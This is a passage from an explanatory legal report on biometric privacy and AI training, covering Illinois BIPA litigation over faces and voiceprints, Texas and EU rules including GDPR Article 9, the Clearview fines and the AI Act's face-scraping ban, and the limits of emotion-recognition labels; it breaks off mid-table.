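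In July 2020 the two men sued Microsoft, and they brought similar suits against Amazon and Google. The evidence showed that two people connected to Microsoft had downloaded the dataset in February 2019. One was a contractor in Washington State who needed photographs to test a face recognition product that Microsoft was thinking of buying. He ran Microsoft's face recognition software on some of the images but found them too poor to use. The other was an intern in New York who was studying how people judge whether two faces look alike. She needed several photographs of the same person, but after looking through the pictures for about half an hour, she found that the dataset did not contain them. Neither was interested in IBM's facial measurements.

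Robart ruled for Microsoft in October 2022. Illinois statutes apply outside the state only when the legislature clearly says so, which it did not do in BIPA. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the events behind their claim happened "primarily and substantially in Illinois". They noted that they lived in Illinois and had taken and uploaded their photographs there. Microsoft might also have stored encrypted pieces of the dataset in a Chicago data centre. Robart held that section 15(b) regulates obtaining biometric data, not storing it, and that Microsoft had obtained the dataset in Washington and New York. He ruled for Amazon on the same ground. The suit against Google was in a California court, which his rulings did not bind.

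Robart's conclusion about Microsoft is reasonable. It would be odd for Illinois law to govern an intern in New York who briefly looked at some pictures and didn't use them. But he did not decide whether IBM's measurements were biometric identifiers, or whether a company breaks the law by downloading them. His reasoning could also protect a company that used such a dataset to train a profitable product in another state.

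The reasoning also makes it harder to sue as data passes from one company to another. Robart distinguished earlier cases in which companies had themselves obtained photographs from people in Illinois and scanned them. Vance and Janecyk had a better argument against IBM, which had made the measurements, and an Illinois federal judge let much of their suit against it proceed in 2020. But IBM's researchers and servers were in New York. People who upload a photograph in Illinois cannot know where someone will later measure the faces in it.

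### Phone calls answered in Virginia

In May 2026 a federal appeals court reached a similar result in a case about voices. Customers in Illinois had phoned the financial company John Hancock about their retirement accounts. Amazon's call-handling service routed the calls, and another company, Pindrop, sometimes used voiceprints to verify the callers' identities. The callers said nobody had asked for their consent.

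In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected the callers' claims against Pindrop and Amazon. It held that Pindrop was an exempt financial institution because banking regulations list checking customers' identities as a financial activity. Amazon won because it had handled the calls outside Illinois, on servers in Virginia. Pindrop was in Georgia and John Hancock was in Massachusetts. The callers argued that the court should consider where they were harmed, but the court approved the trial judge's focus on Amazon's servers.

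In an earlier case, *Svoboda v. Amazon* (2025), the Seventh Circuit paid more attention to the user's location. Amazon lets shoppers try on lipstick or glasses virtually by pointing their phone's camera at their face. The court allowed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others, for everyone who had used the feature in Illinois since September 2016. Amazon's records of billing addresses and internet connections could help show where each shopper had been.

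The two rulings do not directly conflict. Amazon agreed in *Svoboda* that shoppers had to prove they were in Illinois, and the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether proving this would be enough for them to win. The shoppers' phones also captured their faces in Illinois, while Amazon received the callers' voices in Virginia.

The difference matters for AI because a company can usually choose where to train a model. If courts look mainly at the location of the servers, a company could avoid BIPA by computing voiceprints in another state, even if every speaker lives in Chicago. A test based on where people were when they spoke would protect speakers better, but a developer who scrapes old recordings may be unable to find out where the speakers were. Courts could reduce that difficulty by giving weight to whether the developer knew, or could easily have discovered, that it was collecting Illinois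 voices.

### Journalists and narrators against voice AI companies

On 11 May 2026, the day before the Third Circuit decided *McGoveran*, seven Illinois residents sued Google and its parent, Alphabet. The plaintiffs are the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers; the investigative podcasters Yohance Lacour, Alison Flowers and Robin Amer; and the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. Members of the group also sued Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the speech company ElevenLabs that week, according to Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026). In August, The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported that nine companies faced suits over recordings used to train voice AI.

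In late May, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed at least a dozen BIPA suits against AI companies, including several against companies that generate music. In October, a suit claimed that the company behind the chatbot Grok illegally collects biometric data from users who upload photos of their faces for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

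The complaint against Google, Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet* (2026), describes the alleged violation in four steps:

1. Google gathered hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, including the plaintiffs' published work.
2. Software converted the sound into tokens, which are short codes that a model can process, and these preserved how each speaker sounds.
3. Google trained models to predict sequences of tokens, and the models' weights came to contain the speakers' voiceprints.
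4. Google sold products built on the models, some of which now compete with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs claim that Google breached all five of BIPA's duties. They want damages, a share of Google's profits and a list of the sources of its training data. They also ask the court to order Google to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. That order could cost Google much more than damages of $1,000 per person.

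The weakest part of the complaint is its first step, the claim that Google used the plaintiffs' recordings. The plaintiffs infer this because their work is public and Google trained on so much speech, but that does not show that it used any particular audiobook. In the related case, Meta argues, as it did in the Illinois suit over facial data, that the plaintiffs allege no facts showing that it used their recordings, according to a blog post by the privacy company Kaamel. A judge could address this objection by first ordering the company to search its records for the plaintiffs' names and works, and letting the rest of the case proceed only if it finds them.

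The plaintiffs have better evidence for the second step. Their complaint quotes a statement in Google's own research that its tokens capture "speaker characteristics". But under the capability test that several courts have adopted, the plaintiffs will have to show that the tokens could identify a speaker. Tokens may preserve a deep voice or an accent without being distinctive enough to do that.

The complaint against Nvidia has a stronger technical argument. It quotes the company as saying that it used speaker verification models when training one of its voice systems. These models test whether two recordings come from the same person, so they normally compute embeddings that can be used to recognise a speaker. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Nvidia ran such a model on their recordings, but if it did, the resulting embeddings would probably qualify as voiceprints under the capability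 test.

The plaintiffs also rely on the companies' own consent rules. Google requires anyone creating a custom synthetic voice to record a statement that they own the voice and agree to its use. Nvidia advises customers to clone only the voices of people who have consented. These rules show that the companies understood that copying a recognisable voice needs permission, and that Google knew how to ask for it. They are weaker evidence that the companies understood the same about training, because a company may ask for consent mainly to stop customers from impersonating people.

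Nvidia has published the weights of several speech models. The plaintiffs call this a continuing disclosure of their voiceprints, which would be a serious violation if the weights contained any. If the weights contain none, the disclosure claim fails, but the claim that Nvidia collected voiceprints during training could survive.

The plaintiffs must also overcome the argument about territory. They say they made their recordings in Illinois and that the companies sell the resulting products there. Vance and Janecyk also made their photographs in Illinois, and they lost. The new plaintiffs have a stronger case in one respect, because they accuse each company of extracting the voiceprints itself instead of downloading someone else's measurements. Judges in Illinois do not have to follow the Third Circuit, but they may find its focus on servers persuasive.

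Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the suits, as MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported on 4 August. Kaamel notes that earlier cases do not directly establish when a company that trains on public recordings has collected voiceprints. The suits could therefore produce important rulings even if the plaintiffs cannot prove that a company used their work.

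Speakers can also sue without relying on BIPA. David Greene, a former host on the US radio network NPR, sued Google in California over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2026. Listeners can compare Greene's voice with the product's, whereas the Illinois plaintiffs have to prove what happened inside a training system. But a claim like Greene's would do little for a speaker whose voice helped train a model but isn't recognisable in its output.

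### Texas and its exception for AI training

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. Its law covers almost the same identifiers as BIPA but does not require written consent. Companies must generally destroy the data within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. If the company with 10,000 speakers committed one violation against each, it could owe Texas up to $250 million, and the speakers would have no right to a share.

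Texas has obtained larger settlements than any BIPA plaintiffs. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition feature, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion. Google's payment settled claims about location tracking and private browsing as well as biometrics, although the complaint in *Marin* describes it as settling claims about voiceprints and face geometry.

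In 2025 Texas passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It added an exception to the state's biometric statute for the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems. The exception does not apply if someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". TRAIGA also exempts AI developed for certain security purposes, such as preventing fraud.

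A company that trains a face search engine and uses it to identify people therefore still needs consent. A company that trains a voice-cloning model probably does not, because the model imitates people without identifying them. The *Marin* plaintiffs' claims about training would probably fail under this statute, even if they proved that a company had extracted their voiceprints. The exception also seems to cover a model that estimates people's emotions.

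Under TRAIGA, if a company captures a biometric identifier for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exceptions, the rules on possession and destruction apply, along with the penalties. For example, a company could compute face templates to train an avatar, but it would need to follow those rules if it later used the templates to recognise customers in a shop. The attorney general might have trouble discovering the new use, since the company would already hold the templates lawfully.

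TRAIGA also bars companies from inferring consent to scanning merely because a person's picture is publicly available, unless that person made it available. This protects someone whose friend posted a photograph of them, but it gives much less protection to people who posted their own pictures, because a company could argue that doing so counted as consent. This exception is hard to defend, for the same reasons that count against treating publication as consent.

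The best argument for the Texas approach is that it focuses on identification, the use people have most reason to fear. A model that learns what faces look like in general may do little harm to the people in its training data, and asking them all could make it impossible to build. But a model can also cause harm without identifying anyone. Dorcus and Nassif are worried about losing work to synthetic narrators, and a cloned voice can be used for fraud.

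### Washington and Colorado

Washington's 2017 biometric statute does little to restrict AI training because its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, and data generated from them. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is broader. It treats biometric data as health data and includes gait, typing rhythm and voice recordings from which someone could extract a template. Companies need consent to collect more of this data than a requested service requires. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they generally must prove an injury to their business or property, which BIPA does not require.

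Colorado has required consent for collecting biometric identifiers since July 2025. Its definition includes behavioural characteristics and covers data that "can be processed" to identify someone, whether or not it is used that way. The law could therefore protect people with a distinctive walk or way of typing, which BIPA's list does not include. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it, unlike in Illinois.

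### Has BIPA protected people or paid lawyers?

Business groups, including the legal arm of the US Chamber of Commerce in *A Bad Match* (2021), have long argued that BIPA mainly benefits lawyers. Lawyers often take a percentage of a settlement, companies settle because they cannot risk a huge verdict, and many recipients have suffered no obvious loss. Before the 2024 amendment, a restaurant could face larger damages over a time clock than a technology company faced over a database of strangers' faces, because the restaurant's employees scanned their fingers every day.

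The settlements support part of this criticism. Lopez and Hasan put the total from Meta, Google and TikTok at more than $800 million. Facebook's share was $650 million, of which the lawyers received $97.5 million. The judge expected people who filed claims to receive at least $345 each, about a third of BIPA's minimum for a single violation. But most of the money went to users, and the lawyers' 15% share was not unusually large. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000, so without class actions they would probably have received nothing.

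The clearest evidence that BIPA has changed what companies do, even outside Illinois, comes from a BIPA lawsuit against Clearview AI, the face search company. The American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop Clearview's practices, not to win damages. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and to stop offering it to Illinois police for five years. It could still sell to police in other states.

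Other changes probably have several causes. Facebook announced the deletion of more than a billion face templates about eight months after a judge approved its BIPA settlement. The timing suggests that the law contributed but does not prove it, because the company was also facing wider criticism of face recognition. Google leaves face recognition out of its Nest cameras in Illinois, which protects passers-by there but not in other states. According to Mayer Brown, companies trying to reduce their risk under BIPA have for years explored designs that keep biometric data on users' own devices. These designs protect users because a company cannot leak or reuse a template it never receives.

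These examples concern products that recognise people. There is much less evidence that BIPA has changed how companies train models. Vance and Janecyk lost their cases against Microsoft and Amazon. The *Marin* plaintiffs allege that the largest voice AI companies trained on scraped speech without asking permission, even after years of expensive lawsuits over other products. If the plaintiffs are right, the companies either believed that training was lawful or thought the risk was worth taking.

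The 2024 amendment reduces that risk but does not remove it. A company that expected to pay $1,000 per speaker would often find it cheaper to hire volunteers and ask for their consent, since an hour of recorded conversation should cost much less. But this gives the company a reason to ask only if it thinks speakers might find out that it used their voices. A law requiring developers to let people check whether their recordings are in a training set could therefore lead more companies to ask for consent than higher damages would.

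## European data protection law and the AI Act

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process personal data, and even copying or storing the data counts as processing. If the data belongs to a special category, the organisation also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9. In most US states, by contrast, a company may train on a recording unless a particular statute forbids it.

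### A legal basis for training

The six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and legitimate interests. A public university can often rely on its public task. A company that scrapes recordings has no contract with the speakers and no practical way to ask for their consent, so it usually has to rely on legitimate interests.

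The legitimate interest basis has three conditions. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people recorded must not outweigh the company's. The first condition is easy to meet. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can satisfy it, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. That December the European Data Protection Board accepted that AI developers can meet all three conditions, depending partly on whether people could reasonably expect someone to train on their data.

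Under the second condition, a company that scrapes podcasts would have to explain why recordings from paid volunteers would not be enough. The third condition should be much easier to meet for a transcription system than for a voice cloner, which could imitate the podcasters.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the company had announced its plans and given users a way to object. A company that scrapes strangers' recordings usually does neither. The GDPR normally requires it to inform those people, but it can claim an exemption if informing them would take disproportionate effort.

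### When a face or voice needs an exception

A photograph or recording falls under Article 9 if the developer processes it to identify someone uniquely, or if it reveals other information the article lists, such as a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The table shows how this probably applies to five kinds of training.

| Model and training data | Does Article 9 apply? |
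|---|---|
| Image generator, trained on unnamed faces | Not because of the faces, but some pictures may reveal religion or illness |
| Face recognition model, trained on photographs grouped by person | Probably, because software measures each face to tell people apart |
| Transcription system, trained on podcasts | Not because of the voices, but speakers may discuss their health or politics |
| Speaker recognition model, trained on labelled voices | Probably, for the same reason as face recognition |
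| Depression screening model, trained on patients' voices | Yes, because these recordings are health data |

The developer of a face recognition model could dispute the second row, because it wants the finished model to recognise other people and may not care who is in the training set. But training involves telling the people in that set apart, and a regulator would have good reason to treat this as processing for the purpose of identification.

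Legitimate interests can be a lawful basis under the GDPR, but they are not among the ten exceptions that allow processing of special-category data, so a company relying on them also needs one of those exceptions. Explicit consent is one, and it works for recruited participants. Another covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice read this narrowly, requiring a deliberate choice to make the data accessible to everyone. A picture from a friend's album would not qualify, but a self-portrait on a public page might. It is doubtful, though, that posting the self-portrait also makes public a biometric template derived from it, which the person has never seen.

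Under the same judgment, if an organisation collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, Article 9 applies to the whole collection as soon as it contains one sensitive item. Read literally, this rule would cover almost any set of scraped photographs, since some will show someone in a wheelchair or at a place of worship. The Cologne court avoided that result for posts that reveal sensitive facts about other people by holding that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. This makes training workable but does not protect people who don't know they are in the collection.

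### What the research exception allows

Article 9 also has an exception for scientific research, but it applies only when based on a supporting EU or national law, so what researchers may do differs between countries. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets them process special category data without consent if their research requires it and their interest substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. Article 89 of the GDPR also requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and using no more data than the study needs.

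A German university could train a depression screening model on stored recordings of patients without asking each of them, if it could show that the research was important enough and that it had protected the recordings. Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, research includes privately funded work, so a company's laboratory could make the same argument. The argument becomes much weaker once the company uses the recordings to improve a product it sells, because the research exception was not meant to cover that commercial purpose.

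### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, the American face search company, failed at both steps. Its software collects pictures of faces from websites and social media, computes a template from each and stores it with a link to the original page. When a police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the software returns pictures of similar faces with their links, which often lead to a name. *The New York Times* revealed the practice in January 2020, when the company had about three billion pictures. By 2024 it had more than 30 billion, according to the Dutch data protection authority.

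Four EU regulators have fined Clearview:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

France's CNIL found that Clearview had no legitimate interest that could justify the collection, because people who post pictures do not expect those pictures to supply a face search engine for police. The Italian and Dutch authorities also treated the templates as special category data and found that no exception applied. The regulators fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting the data.

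The fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, but they are hard to collect because the regulators have no Clearview assets within reach to seize. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. The regulators answer that the regulation also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and they are probably right. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe.

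Regulators have found it easier to act against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using the software unlawfully. This discourages European agencies from buying the service, but it does not stop American police from searching Europeans' faces.

US courts have power over Clearview, but the company had little money to pay a settlement. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement of privacy claims, including claims under BIPA, that gave the people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, so they will receive more if it does well. The parties valued the stake at about $52 million. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected to the deal, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its business.

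The European fines concerned a searchable database of face templates. A developer that trained a network on scraped faces and then deleted the pictures could argue that it had intruded less on people's interests. It would still need a legal basis for collecting the pictures, and probably an exception that allowed it to measure the faces.

### The ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security camera footage. Companies cannot justify such scraping by arguing that their interests outweigh those of the people in the images, as they can try to do under the GDPR. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

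The AI Act's ban on face scraping may not apply to Clearview. The Act covers foreign companies if they sell their systems in the EU or if someone uses the output there. A company that scrapes Europeans' faces and sells searches only to American police might meet neither condition. The GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers the monitoring of people in the EU wherever the company's customers are.

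The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. The law firm Wiggin's *EU AI ACT* notes that they are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the text. The guidelines say the ban does not cover scraping biometric data other than faces, such as voice samples. It also does not cover building face collections that nobody uses for recognition, including collections for training models where the people are not identified. CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of a developer who scrapes images of faces to train a model that generates fictitious people.

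The ban does not cover voices because Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act mentions only facial images. It would not stop a company from scraping millions of podcasts and videos, computing a voiceprint for each speaker and letting customers search for the name of an unknown caller, as Clearview does with faces. The company would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and would struggle to find one, but regulators could have as much trouble fining it as they have had with Clearview.

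It is less clear which face collections count as identifying nobody. As an example of a prohibited practice, CMS describes an AI company collecting millions of social media photographs without consent "to train facial recognition models". But as Wiggin summarises the exclusion, it seems to permit at least some training collections. The two accounts are consistent only if the exclusion does not cover training a recognition model, or if it depends on whether the developer has labelled the people.

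Three collections show how hard the line is to draw:

- The scraped collection DataComp CommonPool does not sort faces by person, and developers mostly use it to train general models. It probably falls outside the ban. However, anyone who downloads it could compute templates from the faces and search them.
- WebFace42M groups its photographs by person, so a developer could turn it into a search engine with little work. The Commission's guidelines say that a database does not need to have face recognition as its only purpose, as long as someone can use it for that. On this reading, building such a collection today should fall under the ban.
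- A developer who works from a list of names, as the makers of MS-Celeb-1M did, could argue that the scraping is targeted. This is plausible for a list of 50 missing people. If it also worked for a list of two million names, the word "untargeted" would exclude almost nothing.

The best test would be whether the collection is organised so that someone could use a new picture of a person to find that person's other pictures or name. This test would include WebFace42M but not CommonPool, until somebody indexed the faces in it. But the person who indexed them might not have scraped anything, and the ban covers only databases that a system builds by scraping, so a developer could avoid the ban by leaving the scraping to someone else.

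### Sensitive data for finding bias

Developers sometimes need sensitive data to check whether a model treats people fairly. For example, a company cannot easily tell whether its face detector misses more people with dark skin unless it knows the skin colour or ethnic origin of the people in its test pictures. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or have them developed) use special category data for this purpose. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) connects this permission to the Act's requirement that these providers examine their datasets for bias.

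The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The new article also covers providers of all other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use a system. They may process special category data "exceptionally" and only if strictly necessary to find and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Recital 9 describes preventing such bias as a substantial public interest, one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

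A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits reuse technically and applies state-of-the-art protections, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
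6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition would rule out a project like IBM's Diversity in Faces, which had a similar aim but gave its facial measurements to outside researchers. The first condition could also be hard to meet for face data, because Sony's FHIBE contains photographs of people who agreed to this kind of testing. A company that wants to label the ethnic origin of strangers should have to explain why those photographs are not enough.

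The main risk of the wider permission is that "correcting" bias can mean further training. If a detector misses dark-skinned faces, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them, and a company could describe a large new collection as a correction. The condition of strict necessity limits this risk. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing stay strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The deletion rule covers only the data, so what the model learned from these faces remains after the data is deleted.

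### Later dates for high-risk systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the biometric and other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

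The delay matters for training because these duties include rules on data. Under Article 10, a provider has to use datasets that are relevant and sufficiently representative. It also has to document where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. These records would make it easier for an authority to discover undisclosed secondary use.

A system that reaches the market before the deadline is exempt from these duties unless its provider later makes a significant change to its design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a face recognition system for shops in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without documenting where the faces in its training data came from, although the GDPR and the scraping ban would still apply.

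The regulation added one prohibition that concerns people's likenesses. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies to what a system produces, so it requires consent from the person depicted but not from people whose photographs were only used to train the system.

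### The pending reform of the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed to amend the GDPR. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9 would have covered special category data that appears incidentally in training sets. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary critical of strict data protection enforcement, recommended adopting both.

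The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the article on legitimate interests, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. By June at least one government was complaining that "there is not much simplification left", according to the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Ireland began chairing the negotiations in July and restored the article in a draft that leaked in September.

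The governments agreed on their position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's complaints included the lack of a prior impact assessment and weak protection for trade secrets, but it was not voting for stricter limits on training. Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected to the AI clause itself because the GDPR has so far avoided rules for particular technologies, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

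The position described by Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus* would add an Article 88bis allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. People would have the right to object whichever legal basis the company used. Special category data could remain in a training set only if its presence was incidental and residual. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

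noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) argues that this would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and messages or posts from decades ago. noyb also considers the safeguards empty, because the right to object and the general duty to protect data would apply anyway.

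Supporters reply that the change mostly confirms what companies already do. EAIF (2026), an industry group, wrote that under the Commission's version the balancing test stays mandatory and people keep the right to object. Cornelißen agrees that the Council's text keeps the balancing test, because the new article refers to the legal basis that contains it. If so, noyb overstates the change when it describes such training as automatically lawful. A voice-cloning company would still have to show that the speakers' interests did not outweigh its own.

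Critics have a better argument about how regulators would apply the test. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by the teachers' union federation ETUCE, warns that a special article for AI would suggest that such processing has great social value, tilting the balance in companies' favour from the start. ETUCE also found that the leaked draft had dropped safeguards from the Commission's text, including an exclusion for children and protections on data minimisation and transparency. The governments later restored an explicit right to object. That right is of limited use to someone who learns about the training too late, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes.

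For biometric data, the word "incidentally" matters most. The Council of the EU explains that the exception is for developers who did not intend to process sensitive data but end up with some. This would fit a developer who collects street photographs in which some people wear religious clothing. A developer who measures faces on purpose for a face recognition dataset, or a company that gathers recordings to detect depression, would still need consent or another exception.

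The duty to delete sensitive data creates what EAIF calls a "structural paradox", because searching for sensitive data is itself processing. To remove every voice that reveals an illness from a collection of podcasts, a developer would have to run a health classifier on all the speakers, and would then know more about them than if it had left the recordings alone. A sensible rule would require developers to remove sensitive data they notice or that people report, but not to screen everyone.

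The Council's position also includes a rule that pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. A company that buys voice recordings without names might argue that the GDPR therefore does not apply to its use of them. This argument is weaker for voices than for most data, because a buyer with speaker recognition software and a few labelled recordings could identify speakers.

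Some of the people who would have to apply the new rules doubt them. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and covers only one industry, but the change is supposed to make these professionals' work easier.

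None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and it expects to do so in February 2027. The two members leading the work disagree about its aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda", as Stroebele Romero reports. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to follow the current Articles 6 and 9.

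### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR when it left the EU, so developers there must meet the same two requirements. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and no specific ban on scraping faces. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research broadly enough to include commercial projects that can reasonably be described as scientific. It also exempts some interests from the balancing test, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but AI training is not one of them. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that UK data protection law does cover Clearview's conduct and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the company's appeal.

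## How well emotion can be read from faces, voices and body signals

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Even with a legal basis for every recording in a dataset, a developer runs an especially high risk of training a model that doesn't work, because nobody can check directly whether the person in a video was angry. In face recognition, by contrast, a developer can check whether two photographs show the same person.

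### Expression, feeling, label and output

Suppose Priya frowns during a video call at work and her employer's software analyses the clip. Four things are easy to confuse:

- The expression is what her body visibly or measurably does. Her eyebrows move down and together.
- The feeling is what she experiences. She is concentrating on a column of figures and is in a good mood.
- The label is the word an annotator attaches to the clip, in this case "angry".
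- The output is what the model computes from the clip, such as a 72% probability of anger.

A developer who compares the output with the label will count it as correct, but Priya would call it a mistake. A claim that software detects anger with 80% accuracy therefore means little unless the developer explains what was counted as anger.

Emotion labels often differ from what people feel. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people reported their own emotions while exchanging messages with customer service, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement between the self-reports and the annotators' labels averaged 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) summarises earlier research in which readers from a writer's own social group identified the writer's emotions better than other readers did.

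El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared the two for speech. They used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which for two sets of ratings x and y is

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The CCC is 1 when the ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other.

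In a dataset of unscripted monologues, observers' ratings of speakers' emotions agreed weakly with the speakers' own ratings for valence (pleasantness) and hardly at all for arousal (intensity). The concordance correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.30 and −0.04. In a dataset of acted conversations, they were 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, but the actors had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which probably led them to judge themselves much as an observer would.

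A person's own report can also be wrong or incomplete. Some people lack the words for what they feel, and one word can cover several feelings. One participant in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) chose the tags "Energetic" and "Excited", but a diary entry showed that the excitement came only after they had struggled with a difficult problem. Still, if software is supposed to detect how someone feels, that person's account is usually better evidence than a stranger's guess.

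### How developers make an emotion dataset

Many developers use actors to obtain emotional recordings. RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech, features 24 actors, and *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes a subset of 672 clips lasting about 41 minutes in total. The makers of such a collection know which emotion each actor was trying to show. But telling people to look sad encourages them to fall back on stereotypes such as a frown, as Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* explains. A model trained on these clips therefore learns how people perform emotions.

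Other researchers try to induce real emotions in a laboratory. For the WESAD dataset, 15 people wore a wristband while they read neutral text, watched funny videos, meditated and took a stress test. The labels came from the stimulus, so every recording made during the stress test was labelled as stress, even if the person enjoyed it. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) warns that models trained this way often learn to recognise the stimulus instead of the feeling. For example, speaking in front of an audience changes a person's breathing and pulse whether or not they are upset.

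Natural recordings avoid both problems, but usually nobody knows what the speakers felt. Listeners label the emotions in MSP-Podcast, one of the largest such datasets for speech. *Prompt Amplification* describes a version with 116,074 labelled clips, of which about 45% are neutral and 9% angry, so a model trained on it has far fewer examples of anger than of neutral speech.

The source of the labels largely determines what a model can learn:

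| Source of the label | What the model learns to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
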